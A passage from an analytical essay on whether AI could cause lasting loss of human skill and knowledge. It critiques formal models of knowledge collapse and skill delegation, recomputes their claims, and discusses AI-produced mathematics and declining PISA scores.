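Strict irreversibility is by far the less well supported claim. In the modern cases, people who tried to regain a skill never found that they couldn't, even with Fogbank, where the records were poor and the workforce was gone. The Tasmanian case might have been an exception, but the evidence for it is too contested to support much. To argue that people could never relearn to run their society, a proponent needs a further cause, such as an AI that prevents them, and would then be describing loss of control as well as enfeeblement.

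Practical irreversibility is plausible, though nobody has documented it for a whole society. The strongest evidence is that recovery can come too slowly. Relearning how to make Fogbank took eight years, and aviation regulators were still issuing voluntary guidance a quarter of a century after their first warning. The claim that recovery might be in nobody's interest rests mostly on an argument about incentives, which is strongest where AI is reliable, everyone depends on the same systems and no enemy threatens them. Cost looks like a smaller obstacle for any single skill, since the $69 million spent on Fogbank is little to a rich country, but nobody knows what it would cost to recover hundreds of skills at once with few people able to teach any of them.

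Skeptics can therefore deny that a society would be stuck forever just because its people had forgotten how to run it. But this doesn't refute premise 3, because a loss that takes ten years to repair still satisfies the premise if the damage arrives in a week.

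## A model in which shared human knowledge collapses

So far, the claim that people might lose a skill and never bother to recover it has rested on a loose argument about incentives. A skeptic can fairly ask for a mechanism precise enough to show what has to be true for it to work. The most developed one comes from three MIT researchers, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026). Their paper, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describes a society in which everybody uses AI sensibly and gains from it at first, while the knowledge they all share slowly disappears.

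The working paper is purely theoretical, has not been peer reviewed, and doesn't discuss enfeeblement by name. Kallel and El Louadi complain that within days of its release, people on social media were saying it had proved that AI would destroy human knowledge. The paper's result is conditional, and most of the serious dispute is about whether the conditions hold.

### Two kinds of knowledge

The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, uses investing as an example. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from government bonds and how the economy is doing. She also needs context-specific knowledge, such as how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money. People usually learn both at once, but only the general knowledge is much use to anyone else.

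In the model, each person makes two guesses, one about a quantity that matters to everybody and changes over time, and one about a quantity that matters only to her. A guess counts as right if it falls within one unit of the true value. In the simplest version, she gains 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise.

The stock of general knowledge, $X$, is the precision of the public information about the shared quantity, or one divided by the variance of the error. A guess based on this information is right about 95 percent of the time if $X$ is 4, and about 8 percent of the time if $X$ is 0.01. Anyone can use this stock, including people who have made no effort to learn.

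Learning effort $e$ lowers a person's utility by $e^\alpha/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. Her effort improves her guess about her own case and also adds a little to the public stock of knowledge, as when a radiologist works out a puzzling scan and tells her colleagues what it was. Her contribution to the stock is too small to affect her, so she learns only to improve the guess about her own case. AI gives her advice about that case with precision $\tau$. In the basic version, the advice contains no information about the shared quantity.

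Better advice therefore gives people less reason to learn, because it supplies most of what they wanted from learning. People have more reason to learn when the stock of general knowledge is larger, because getting their own case right benefits them only if they also get the shared quantity right.

### How the stock grows and goes out of date

From one period to the next, the stock follows the rule

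$$\frac{1}{X'} = \frac{1}{X+\lambda I e} + \Sigma^2.$$

Here $X'$ is the next period's stock, $\lambda$ is the public knowledge that a unit of effort yields, $I$ is the number of people who share what they learn, and $\Sigma^2$ is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date. People start with the current stock, $X$, and add $\lambda I e$ by learning, where $e$ is the effort each person makes. Their remaining uncertainty is one divided by that total, and changes in the world then add $\Sigma^2$ to it.

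Because of that last term, the stock can never exceed $1/\Sigma^2$, however hard people work. Shared knowledge would also disappear slowly under this rule. If everyone stopped learning when the stock was at its maximum, half of it would be left after one period, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after ninety-nine. Each period brings a new cohort of learners, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't say how many years a period lasts.

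A stock of zero means that the world has changed so much since anyone studied it that the books no longer help, even if they survive. That is a reasonable description of finance, programming and parts of medicine, where new investments, languages and diseases keep appearing. It doesn't fit anatomy, which Acemoglu and colleagues give as an example of general knowledge, because the human skeleton isn't changing, and if $\Sigma^2$ is zero, the stock can never fall.

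### Why a small stock can shrink to nothing

If the stock of shared knowledge is already small, its recovery depends on whether people put in more effort than they need to maintain it.

Setting $X'$ equal to $X$ in the rule gives the effort needed:

$$\lambda I e = \frac{\Sigma^2X^2}{1-\Sigma^2X}\approx\Sigma^2X^2.$$

So if a small stock halves, people need only a quarter as much effort to sustain it. (When they know very little about something, they don't lose much when it changes.)

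The effort people supply depends on what they gain from it. A little more effort costs a person $e^{\alpha-1}$ per unit. Her gain is the chance that she gets the shared quantity right, multiplied by a factor $B$ for how much the extra effort improves her chance of getting her own case right. When $X$ is small, her chance of getting the shared quantity right is about $0.8\sqrt{X}$, and $B$ hardly changes. She stops adding effort when cost and gain are equal:

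$$e^{\alpha-1}\approx 0.8\,B\sqrt{X}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \propto X^{\frac{1}{2(\alpha-1)}}.$$

As $X$ approaches zero, needed effort and supplied effort both approach zero, and the one with the larger exponent gets there faster. People therefore supply too little, and the stock keeps shrinking, if

$$\frac{1}{2(\alpha-1)} > 2, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \alpha < 1.25.$$

This condition sets a minimum for effort elasticity, which is how strongly people cut their learning effort when its private reward falls. In the model, the elasticity is $1/(\alpha-1)$, which is 4 when $\alpha$ is 1.25. Zero knowledge is therefore a trap only if a 1 percent fall in the reward for learning makes people cut their effort by more than about 4 percent.

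Consider two communities, one with $\alpha=1.2$ and one with $\alpha=1.5$. For simplicity, let $\Sigma^2$ and $\lambda I$ both equal 1. Suppose people in each community supply exactly the effort needed when the stock is 0.02, and then something halves the stock to 0.01.

| | $\alpha=1.2$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effort elasticity | 5 | 2 |
| Effort now needed, compared with before | 25 percent | 25 percent |
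| Effort now supplied, compared with before | 18 percent | 50 percent |
| Stock one period later | 0.00997 | 0.0101 |

In the community with the higher elasticity, people supply less than is needed to maintain the stock, so it falls a little further and they have even less reason to learn. In the other community, people supply twice what is needed, and the stock starts to climb back towards 0.02.

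### When the high-knowledge state disappears

If the AI is not too accurate, a community with $\alpha$ below 1.25 can settle either at zero or in a high-knowledge state, where people know enough to find learning worthwhile and learn enough to keep it worthwhile. If the stock of knowledge is above a tipping point between these two states, it moves towards the high state, and if it is below that point, it falls towards zero.

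More accurate AI lowers the high state and raises the tipping point. At some level of accuracy the two meet, and beyond that level neither exists, so shared knowledge eventually falls to zero wherever it started. Because they meet well above zero, a slight improvement in the AI can change the long-run outcome from a fair amount of knowledge to none, although the decline still takes many periods. When accuracy is just below that level, better advice even leaves people less informed about their own cases, because they cut their own learning by more than the AI adds.

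If more people share what they learn, a community can tolerate only slightly more accurate AI. In very large communities, the collapse threshold grows only with the logarithm of $I$. With $\alpha=1.2$, if a thousand times as many people share their knowledge, the tolerable precision rises by about 2.8, which is the difference between advice that is right 95 percent of the time and 99 percent of the time.

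Communities with $\alpha$ above 1.25 have no tipping point, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that their stock of general knowledge also tends to zero as the AI's accuracy grows without limit. If AI raises a person's chance of judging her own case correctly from 95 to 99.7 percent, extra effort improves that chance by only about an eighteenth as much as it did before. With $\alpha=1.5$, she isn't especially sensitive to rewards, but she has almost nothing to gain from effort, so she cuts it to roughly 1/330 of its earlier level even before the stock of general knowledge starts to fall.

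Kallel and El Louadi write that their simplified version of the model has no meaningful collapse region if people's effort responds only weakly to AI. In the original model, a weak response rules out the trap but doesn't protect shared knowledge against extremely accurate advice.

### Whether switching off the AI would help

The trap matters for premise 3 of the enfeeblement argument, that people cannot undo the loss in time. If $\alpha$ is above 1.25, a community that switches off its AI will recover from any stock of knowledge above zero. If $\alpha$ is below 1.25, there is a lower tipping point that remains even without AI. A community that has fallen below it won't recover by switching off its AI, because people know too little for further learning to be worth the effort.

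That is the mechanism the skeptic asked for. It makes the collapse irreversible in practice, though not strictly, because a government could still pay or compel people to learn. The model leaves out that possibility.

Acemoglu and colleagues recommend acting earlier. In the Stone Center's summary, governments would first suspend agentic AI until the stock of shared knowledge had recovered past the tipping point, then permanently cap the AI's accuracy. In very large communities, the best cap is $1/\alpha$ of the collapse threshold, or about 83 percent of it when $\alpha=1.2$. A regulator is very unlikely to know $\alpha$ or the threshold well enough to apply this.

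Kallel and El Louadi think the cap is politically hopeless in any case. No developer wants to make its own product worse, and countries would struggle to agree on what accuracy means or to check that others were limiting it. They accept that individual professions could manage a similar limit, since several already restrict how people may give advice. They prefer the model's other remedy, better pooling and checking of what people learn. Universities, professional bodies and open repositories can do that without a treaty. In the model, better sharing always improves the high-knowledge state, but because of the logarithm it would do little against AI that keeps getting more accurate.

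### Advice that is worthless on its own

The collapse to exactly zero depends on assuming that knowledge of one's own case is worth nothing without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has observed a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. The assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because in the model the doctor can rely on what someone else has worked out about the disease and made public.

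It is still extreme to assume that knowledge about one's own case is worthless without shared knowledge. A patient who knows that penicillin gives her a rash is better off for knowing it, even if nobody understands allergies. If such knowledge has any value of its own, people keep learning a little even when there is no shared knowledge, and their effort restores some of it, so shared knowledge can't stay at zero. But if that value is small, the community can still get stuck at a low level of shared knowledge, with a tipping point between it and the high level.

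### Experts who keep learning anyway

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only for her own case. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out the people who keep knowledge alive. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who studied why women live so long after they can no longer have children. Grandmothers go on working, and much of their effort benefits their descendants. Robbins argues that older experts likewise check, correct and pass on what a profession knows. They do it for their apprentices and their reputations, so better AI advice doesn't take away their reasons for doing it.

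Robbins is right that the stock of shared knowledge can't stay at zero if older experts add even a small fixed amount each period. She points out that Acemoglu and colleagues prove much the same thing about knowledge supplied by machines. But old experts were once novices, so the amount they add isn't fixed and depends on how hard earlier cohorts worked. Unless something keeps some of the young learning, older experts only delay the collapse by a few decades.

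Some of the young probably would keep learning, as the contest programmers and Go players did, and in this model that supports the skeptic's case. Suppose most people in a community have $\alpha=1.2$ but a minority has $\alpha=1.5$. As the stock shrinks, the majority's effort falls in proportion to $X^{2.5}$ and the minority's in proportion to $X$, while the effort needed to maintain the stock falls in proportion to $X^2$. Close to zero, the minority's effort alone is therefore more than enough. Even a few such people keep the stock from falling to zero, though if there are very few of them it may settle at a very low level.

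The model also leaves out people whose job is to produce general knowledge, such as the scientists, textbook writers and standards bodies that real societies pay for. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the mechanism and thinks markets make it worse, because they reward private prediction and neglect checking, replication and public reasoning. He suggests that something similar has already happened to skilled trades in Britain, but gives no figures. Even if societies pay too little for general knowledge, as he argues, they pay something, and a small contribution makes a large difference when general knowledge is near zero.

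### The elasticity nobody has measured

Kallel and El Louadi call effort elasticity the model's "unmeasured linchpin", and Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate it for any field. An elasticity above 4 would be high by the standards of other human behaviour. Raj Chetty and colleagues (2011) reviewed estimates of how strongly working hours respond to pay, and put that elasticity below 1. But participants in the fractions experiment could have a machine do their sums, which most people can't do with their working hours.

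The figure probably varies widely between fields. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep learning because they have licences and reputations to protect and may be liable for mistakes. They expect effort to be much more elastic where people learn for purely practical reasons and nobody checks. Acemoglu and colleagues agree about medicine, where years of compulsory training set a minimum. So shared knowledge might collapse in one occupation and thrive in another, which would be less severe than a whole society losing the ability to run itself.

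Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the elasticity by following teams or firms that get AI assistants at different times and counting what their members contribute to shared repositories and documentation. They acknowledge that this would capture only the short-run response. A move into private channels could also look like a real decline, which also complicates the Stack Overflow evidence.

Another problem is that their elasticity measures how strongly effort falls as AI becomes more accurate, while the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort falls as the reward for learning falls. The person who cut her effort to one 330th had an elasticity of only 2 in the second sense, so a researcher who saw her stop learning might wrongly conclude that her community was in the trap. To tell the difference, researchers would have to vary the reward while keeping the AI the same, for example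 by paying some employees a bonus for passing a test without the AI.

Kallel and El Louadi also suggest that the theory fails if AI advice doesn't eventually get worse in fields where shared knowledge has declined. This follows from their version of the model, in which the AI draws on the shared stock of knowledge. In the original, the AI's accuracy stays fixed while people lose the general knowledge that made its advice useful. Advice that stayed accurate would therefore not be evidence against the original model.

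### AI as a source of general knowledge

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi think this assumption is the most open to refutation. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. They also point out that AI can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, which raises $\lambda$, the public yield of her effort. Finally, they object that dividing knowledge into two fixed kinds leaves no room for new abilities, such as judging a machine's work, that might partly replace the old ones.

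Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate some of this. In one extension, more accurate AI also helps people pool what they learn, so $I$ grows exponentially with $\tau$. Knowledge still dwindles unless $I$ grows extremely fast. As advice improved from 95 to 99.7 percent accuracy, $I$ would have to grow roughly 270,000-fold with $\alpha=1.2$, and about 150-fold with $\alpha=1.5$. In another extension, people's public contribution doesn't fall in proportion to their effort. If it varies with the square root of effort, for instance, knowledge can get stuck at zero only when the elasticity exceeds 8.

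The extension that matters most adds a flow of machine-made knowledge, $m$, to the public stock in every period:

$$\frac{1}{X'} = \frac{1}{X+\lambda I e+m} + \Sigma^2.$$

The stock then always stays above zero. More accurate personal advice still lowers it, as Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise, but only if $m$ stays the same. The companies that improve AI's advice are also trying to improve its research, so $m$ may well rise along with $\tau$. The stock would then grow or shrink depending on which effect is larger, and nobody has estimated either.

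Acemoglu and colleagues think machines can make real discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in board games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. In other fields, they warn, AI may just recycle AI-written material. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study that danger in a separate model. Each person can do their share of a task, leave it to AI or do nothing. What the AI writes enters the training data of later AI and makes it worse. Each person's choice to use AI is sensible, but together these choices leave everyone worse off. The size of the loss depends on how strongly AI output feeds back into training and how much reason people have to do the task unaided.

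### New mathematics from a machine

AI has gone furthest in producing general knowledge in mathematics, but there is a history of false claims about its results there. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager said GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had only found solutions that other people had already published (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

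A year later, the claims are much harder to dismiss. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

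Mathematicians have so far verified only some of this work. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty number theory manuscripts. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check. About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that such a check doesn't show that a result is new or important.

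In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT says he expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious. He complains that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

OpenAI's most famous claims are also unsettled. In September it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. In late October the company announced three more results and released two of them for experts to study. It is withholding the third,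 a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it.

Even if many of these results fail, it is no longer reasonable to assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge in mathematics. But mathematics is a favourable case, because Lean can check a proof in hours, while doctors may need years to find out whether a treatment works. Theorems also stay true, so $\Sigma^2$ is close to zero and the stock of mathematical knowledge was never likely to collapse. A steady flow of sound medical discoveries from AI would be much stronger evidence against the model, because medical knowledge goes out of date.

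### More knowledge and no more capable people

Suppose that flow does arrive, in medicine and everywhere else. The extended model shows how little machines would have to contribute. If people stopped learning altogether, the stock would settle at

$$X = \frac{m}{2}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{4}{\Sigma^2 m}}-1\right).$$

With $\Sigma^2=1$, the largest possible stock is 1. The stock settles at 0.62 if $m$ is 1, at 0.27 if $m$ is 0.1, and at about 0.1 even if $m$ is only 0.01. Machines can therefore prevent the collapse even when no human is learning anything.

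People in such a society could do very well by the model's own measure of welfare. They would get accurate advice about their own cases, use plenty of general knowledge and make no effort. But $X$ measures the knowledge people can use, not how many of them understand it. They could be as helpless as the people of Lockland, even with more knowledge available to them.

A skeptic who cites AI's work in mathematics has a good reply to the prediction that shared knowledge will vanish, but not to the worry about enfeeblement. The proponents' premises are about what people can still do, and they could all be true even if society's stock of knowledge were growing faster than ever.

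Recent AI mathematics already shows that people can have a result without understanding its proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If the proof is correct, mathematicians can use the result, but they haven't learned how to prove anything like it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that people find new techniques, and connections between fields, by working through hard problems.

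That may change as the writing improves. Mathematicians could learn a great deal from a clear explanation of a surprising proof, as Go players seem to have learned from Go programs. Nobody has shown that mathematicians are becoming less able, and it is far too early to tell.

For now, mathematicians still have work that computers can't do. Lean can catch a sign error in a formalised proof, but Hansen's team had to notice that the Navier–Stokes code doesn't match the Navier–Stokes paper. If fewer people learn this kind of checking, the stock of theorems could keep growing while fewer people can tell whether a proof establishes what its paper claims.

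## A model in which lost skill is not relearned

A society could have every theorem written down and nobody able to check one, so a model of enfeeblement has to track what people can do as well as what is known. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) propose such a model and conclude that a society that delegates its work to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. If they are right, premise 3, that people cannot undo the loss in time, is true by a wide margin.

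The paper is a preprint by three electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, and nobody seems to have published a reply to it. But the model is simple enough to check with a calculator, and the claim about centuries doesn't follow from it.

### Two equations

The model tracks average human capability, $H$, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill), and delegation, $D$, the share of tasks people hand to AI. The AI's own capability, $K$, is on the same scale as $H$ and stays fixed. (Here $K$ and $\alpha$ don't mean what they meant in the earlier models.) Capability changes at the rate

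$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD.$$

People learn at a speed set by $\alpha$, but only from the share of tasks they still do, $1-D$. They learn faster if they already have some skill to build on, and more slowly as they approach mastery. Without the small number $\varepsilon$, usually 0.01, people who start with no skill, such as children, could never learn. The last term represents forgetting, which happens at rate $\beta$ and only to the extent that people delegate.

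Delegation changes at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=D(1-D)\left[\gamma(K-H)+\delta D\right].$$

The first term in the brackets increases delegation when the AI is better than people are and decreases it when the AI is worse. The second term is social pressure, which makes people delegate more because others do. The factor $D(1-D)$ slows changes in delegation when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

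A population can settle into an autonomous state, where people have full skill and delegate nothing, or a dependent state, where they have no skill and delegate everything. As long as $K$ is below 1, both states are stable, and a population drifts towards one or the other depending on which side of a boundary it starts. When $K$ reaches 1, the AI is as good as the best people, and the autonomous state stops being stable. Any delegation then tends to spread until everyone depends on the AI.

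### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues report a much earlier critical threshold, at about $K=0.85$, where average capability dropped most steeply. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps at fifty values of $K$, with random variation and an AI that failed 5 percent of the time. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at $K=0.85$ and 0.16 at $K=0.90$.

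The equations don't change qualitatively at $K=0.85$. Park and colleagues explain that in the simulation, chance pushes people across the boundary before $K$ reaches 1. The starting point probably matters at least as much. With the paper's baseline values ($\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.03$, $\gamma=\delta=0.5$) and $K=0.85$, the boundary passes through the point where $H$ is about 0.94 and $D$ is about 0.09. The simulated people start at 0.8 and 0.1, so under the equations they would become dependent even without chance. A population that started at 0.95 and 0.02 would become fully autonomous with the same AI.

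So 0.85 isn't a property of AI that a regulator could look up. This matters because Park and colleagues also estimate $K$ for real systems, by dividing the systems' scores on four benchmarks by those of human experts. They put GPT-4 at 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, at 0.96, so society would have passed the threshold years ago. They accept that exam scores overstate competence at real work, and describe the threshold as hypothetical and not yet observed.

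### How long relearning would take

Suppose people have lost all their skill and the AI is switched off, so that $D=0$. The time they need to get back to half of full capability follows from the first equation. Park and colleagues don't do this calculation, but it takes one line:

$$t=\int_0^{0.5}\frac{dH}{\alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)}=\frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon}\approx\frac{4.6}{\alpha}\quad\text{for }\varepsilon=0.01.$$

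The paper instead gives a timescale of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, it says reaching half capability takes about 2,000 units of time, but the equation gives about 92.

The longer figure is calculated as if learning stayed at its very slow $H=0$ rate throughout. But people learn faster as they regain skill, and by $H=0.01$ they are learning about twice as fast as at the start. The 2,000 figure is also inconsistent with another passage in the same paper, which reports recovery times of 77.8 units for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 28.0 for $\varepsilon=0.25$. Those times are almost exactly what the integral gives for a recovery from $H=0.01$ to $H=0.5$.

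Recovery also no longer takes centuries. With the baseline values, full delegation reduces capability from 1 to 0.01 in about 153 time units. If that period corresponds to the decade in the paper's example, people who then stopped using AI would return to half of full capability in about five years and to 90 percent in about eight. Recovery is somewhat faster than the loss, whereas Park and colleagues call it "orders of magnitude slower".

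The model's idea of irreversible loss comes partly from biology. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, has lost about 87 percent of its ancestral genes because its host does the work those genes once did. It can't get them back, since it has nowhere to copy them from. But people can often relearn lost skills from records or from others who remember, as the Navy and the makers of Fogbank did.

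### Why people would keep delegating

In this model, people stay dependent on AI because they keep using it, and a society that stops always recovers. This makes the model less pessimistic than that of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which a community can know so little that switching off the AI doesn't help.

The second equation makes it very hard for delegation to stop growing. With the baseline values and $K=0.85$, once people delegate more than 15 percent of their tasks, social pressure alone keeps delegation growing, even if everyone has perfect skill and does the work better than the AI. The only thing in the equation that counteracts this pressure is people being better than the AI. The equation leaves out employers who insist on practice, licensing boards and people who like doing the work. It also rules out a fashion for doing things by hand, because other people's choices can only make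 a person delegate more.

If a government banned the AI until people had recovered, the ban could end safely only if they were better than the AI and delegated very little. At $K=1$ or above, nobody can be better than the AI, so people would become dependent again. This is a precise version of practical irreversibility, but it is also an assumption about how people choose, and the paper offers little evidence for it. Park and colleagues cite findings that programmers accepted more of an AI's suggestions over six months and that doctors accepted wrong diagnoses from an AI. Neither finding shows that people would keep delegating after seeing their skills collapse.

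Who gets to decide may matter more than what most people prefer. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model decisions as the work of coalitions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American research institute. They propose ways to measure how power shifts between coalitions, to find the point after which people could no longer take power back. They also note that there is no widely accepted measure of the erosion of human agency, so it is hard to say whether any real society is near that point.

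### Four forgetting rates from four numbers

Park and colleagues say they calibrated the model to four fields. For each, they took one reported decline and the time over which it was supposed to have happened, and solved for the forgetting rate:

$$\beta=-\frac{\ln(1-\text{decline})}{\text{time}}.$$

| Field | Decline used | Time | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils with a chatbot | 17 percent | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
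| Polish colonoscopy doctors | 21 percent | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| GPS users | 30 percent | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Airline pilots | 38 percent | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

A formula with one adjustable number will reproduce any single observation exactly, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. Park and colleagues concede this, but they think it is significant that the same equations fit such different fields. The equations would have fit any four declines equally well. Someone would have to measure the same people at least three times to test the shape of the decline.

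Several of the declines don't measure forgetting. The Turkish pupils had failed to learn something, which is a separate process in the model. The 30 percent loss for GPS use comes from a correlation of $-0.68$ between people's GPS use and the change in their spatial memory, but a correlation describes how closely two things go together and can't be converted into a percentage loss. For the pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38 percent failure rate on a task as a 38 percent loss of skill. This assumes that nearly all of the pilots would once have passed, which a single test can't show.

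The evidence for slow recovery is even weaker. According to the paper, the Turkish pupils who used the hint-giving tutor "recovered fully", while those who delegated had persistent deficits. But the pupils with the tutor had not fallen behind, and the experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to show that a deficit persisted.

### Mathematics scores and the internet

The paper's main test uses PISA, an international exam for fifteen-year-olds. The average mathematics score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. It had fallen another 9 points, to 463, by 2025, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

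Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using the share of people online as the measure of delegation. The fit accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation with three adjustable numbers, but most of that variation is between countries. In 2025 the best and worst OECD countries were 145 points apart in mathematics, while the average had moved by 28 points in nineteen years. A model that kept every country at its own first score would also do well by this measure. The equation needs a starting score for each country too. If those came from the data, the comparison with rival models isn't quite fair, because those models' starting scores have to be estimated for each country.

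The share of people online is also a strange measure of delegation. In Sweden it was 97 percent in 2022, so the equation, taken literally, implies that Swedish pupils did 3 percent of their mathematics themselves.

The larger problem is that two things that change steadily over the same years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Internet use rose almost everywhere after 2003, but so did other things, such as smartphone use in bed or, more recently, absence from school. Comparing countries helps only if those with more internet use don't also differ in other ways that affect scores. These countries do differ, because they tend to be richer and to have started with higher scores, which had further to fall.

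Park and colleagues point out that scores fell more where more people were online and that the decline began before the pandemic, but they say they can't establish causation. The newer results suggest that many other factors affect scores. According to the OECD, mathematics scores changed between 2015 and 2025 by −1 point per decade in Korea, −3 in Japan and +1 in Singapore, but by −45 in Finland, even though nearly everyone in all four countries is online. But Indonesia, which the preprint describes as a low-adoption country with modest gains, lost 24 points per decade over the same period as more of its people went online, which is at least the direction the model predicts.

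The OECD finds no single explanation for the decline. It mentions rising absence, more class time lost to keeping order, changing reading habits and less willingness to make an effort on tests that don't count for anything. The last could lower scores even if pupils knew as much as before. Schleicher, who runs the organisation's education work, says in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* that the data "do not give us the answer" about the general fall in performance.

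### A child who needs 390 years

The fit to PISA gives a learning rate of $\alpha=0.013$ without a unit of time, but the unit must be a year to match the scores. With the fitted rates, a country that scores 500 and has 90 percent of its people online loses about 1.6 points per unit of time. If the unit is a year, its score falls by just under 30 points between 2003 and 2022, which is close to the actual OECD decline. If the unit is a month, the score falls by more than 200 points, and if it is the gap between one PISA test and the next, the score falls by less than 10.

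In the fit, a score of 500 corresponds to $H$ of about 0.64. By the same integral as before, a child who started with no mathematics and never delegated any of it would need about 390 years to reach that level. Even with the highest value of $\alpha$ in the paper's confidence interval, 0.038, she would need about 135 years. Real children reach it in about ten years. In the fitted model, nobody can gain more than about 2.6 points a year, whereas the OECD estimates that students around that age gain about 20.

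The fitted number therefore can't be the speed at which people learn. PISA tests a new group of fifteen-year-olds each time, and $\alpha$ seems to capture how slowly a country's average drifts as one group replaces another, so using it to predict how long a society would take to relearn anything would be a mistake. If we instead choose $\alpha$ so that a child reaches the 2003 average in ten years, $\alpha$ is about 0.51 per year, and a society that had lost all its mathematics would return to half capability in about nine years.

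The test also does not check for the trap, because it takes delegation from the internet figures and does not use the second equation, which determines whether people stay dependent.

### What proponents can take from the model

The model is still useful to proponents because it specifies what they need to show. It describes how a population could lose a skill and never relearn it, even though it always could have, because at each moment the AI was better and everyone else was using it. Hendrycks and Mazeika sketched a similar process in words, and the model spells out the conditions for it.

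The model also gives some support to keeping people in practice. At $K=0.9$, capability settled at 0.13 with an AI that never failed and at 0.35 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this policy as preserving "the majority of human capability", but people would still have lost more than two thirds of it. In their simulations, even two days a week without AI left capability at 0.53.

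They also consider the skeptic's reply that people freed from one task will become good at another, as happened when machines took over farm work. In a version of the model with two skills, total capability rises slightly if people put all the time they save on one skill into the other. Once the AI can do both, both skills collapse. This fairly challenges anyone who relies on the history of farming, but the model has only two skills, so people soon run out of other things to learn.

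The model is less useful for explaining why AI should differ from the calculator. Park and colleagues say the difference is scope, because calculators cover about 1 percent of mental tasks and AI might cover 80 percent by 2030. They may well be right, but neither of the model's equations includes a term for scope.

Average capability, $H$, also doesn't show whether a society still has enough specialists. It would be 0.05 if one person in twenty had kept full skill and the rest had none. Even in the simulation, some people delegate little and stay skilled. Park and colleagues report that the equations predict considerably more loss than the simulation because they treat everyone as identical.

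Researchers could test the part of the model that matters most for premise 3 by taking AI away from people who had relied on it for a year or two, measuring how fast their skills returned, and then offering AI back. The equations predict that the skills would return, but that most people would then choose to rely on AI and lose them again. If many people instead kept working unaided for part of the week, the trap would need a different explanation.

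## Whether enfeeblement is a catastrophe of its own or makes others worse

Even if people lose skills to AI and never relearn them, a skeptic can doubt that this belongs on a list of catastrophic AI risks alongside engineered pandemics. Whether she is right depends partly on what the list is for.

### What people compare when they rank risks

Someone ranking risks may want to know how likely each one is, how bad it would be, or whether people could undo it. A government deciding what to fund also needs to know how soon it has to act, how many people are already working on the problem, and how much further work would help. The same risk can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

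Experiments on learning suggest that some loss of skill is very likely, but a loss that stops a society from running itself is much less certain. The loss could be a nuisance or a disaster, and people could probably undo it but might not try. The worst harm may be decades away, which makes enfeeblement look less urgent than next year's cyberattacks, but the easiest time to act may come long before then, because a country can learn from its retired engineers only while they are alive.

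Few researchers work on enfeeblement, so one more might achieve a lot, depending on the aim. Maintaining the skills of a few thousand specialists is fairly easy, but persuading a whole population to do its own thinking may be impossible.

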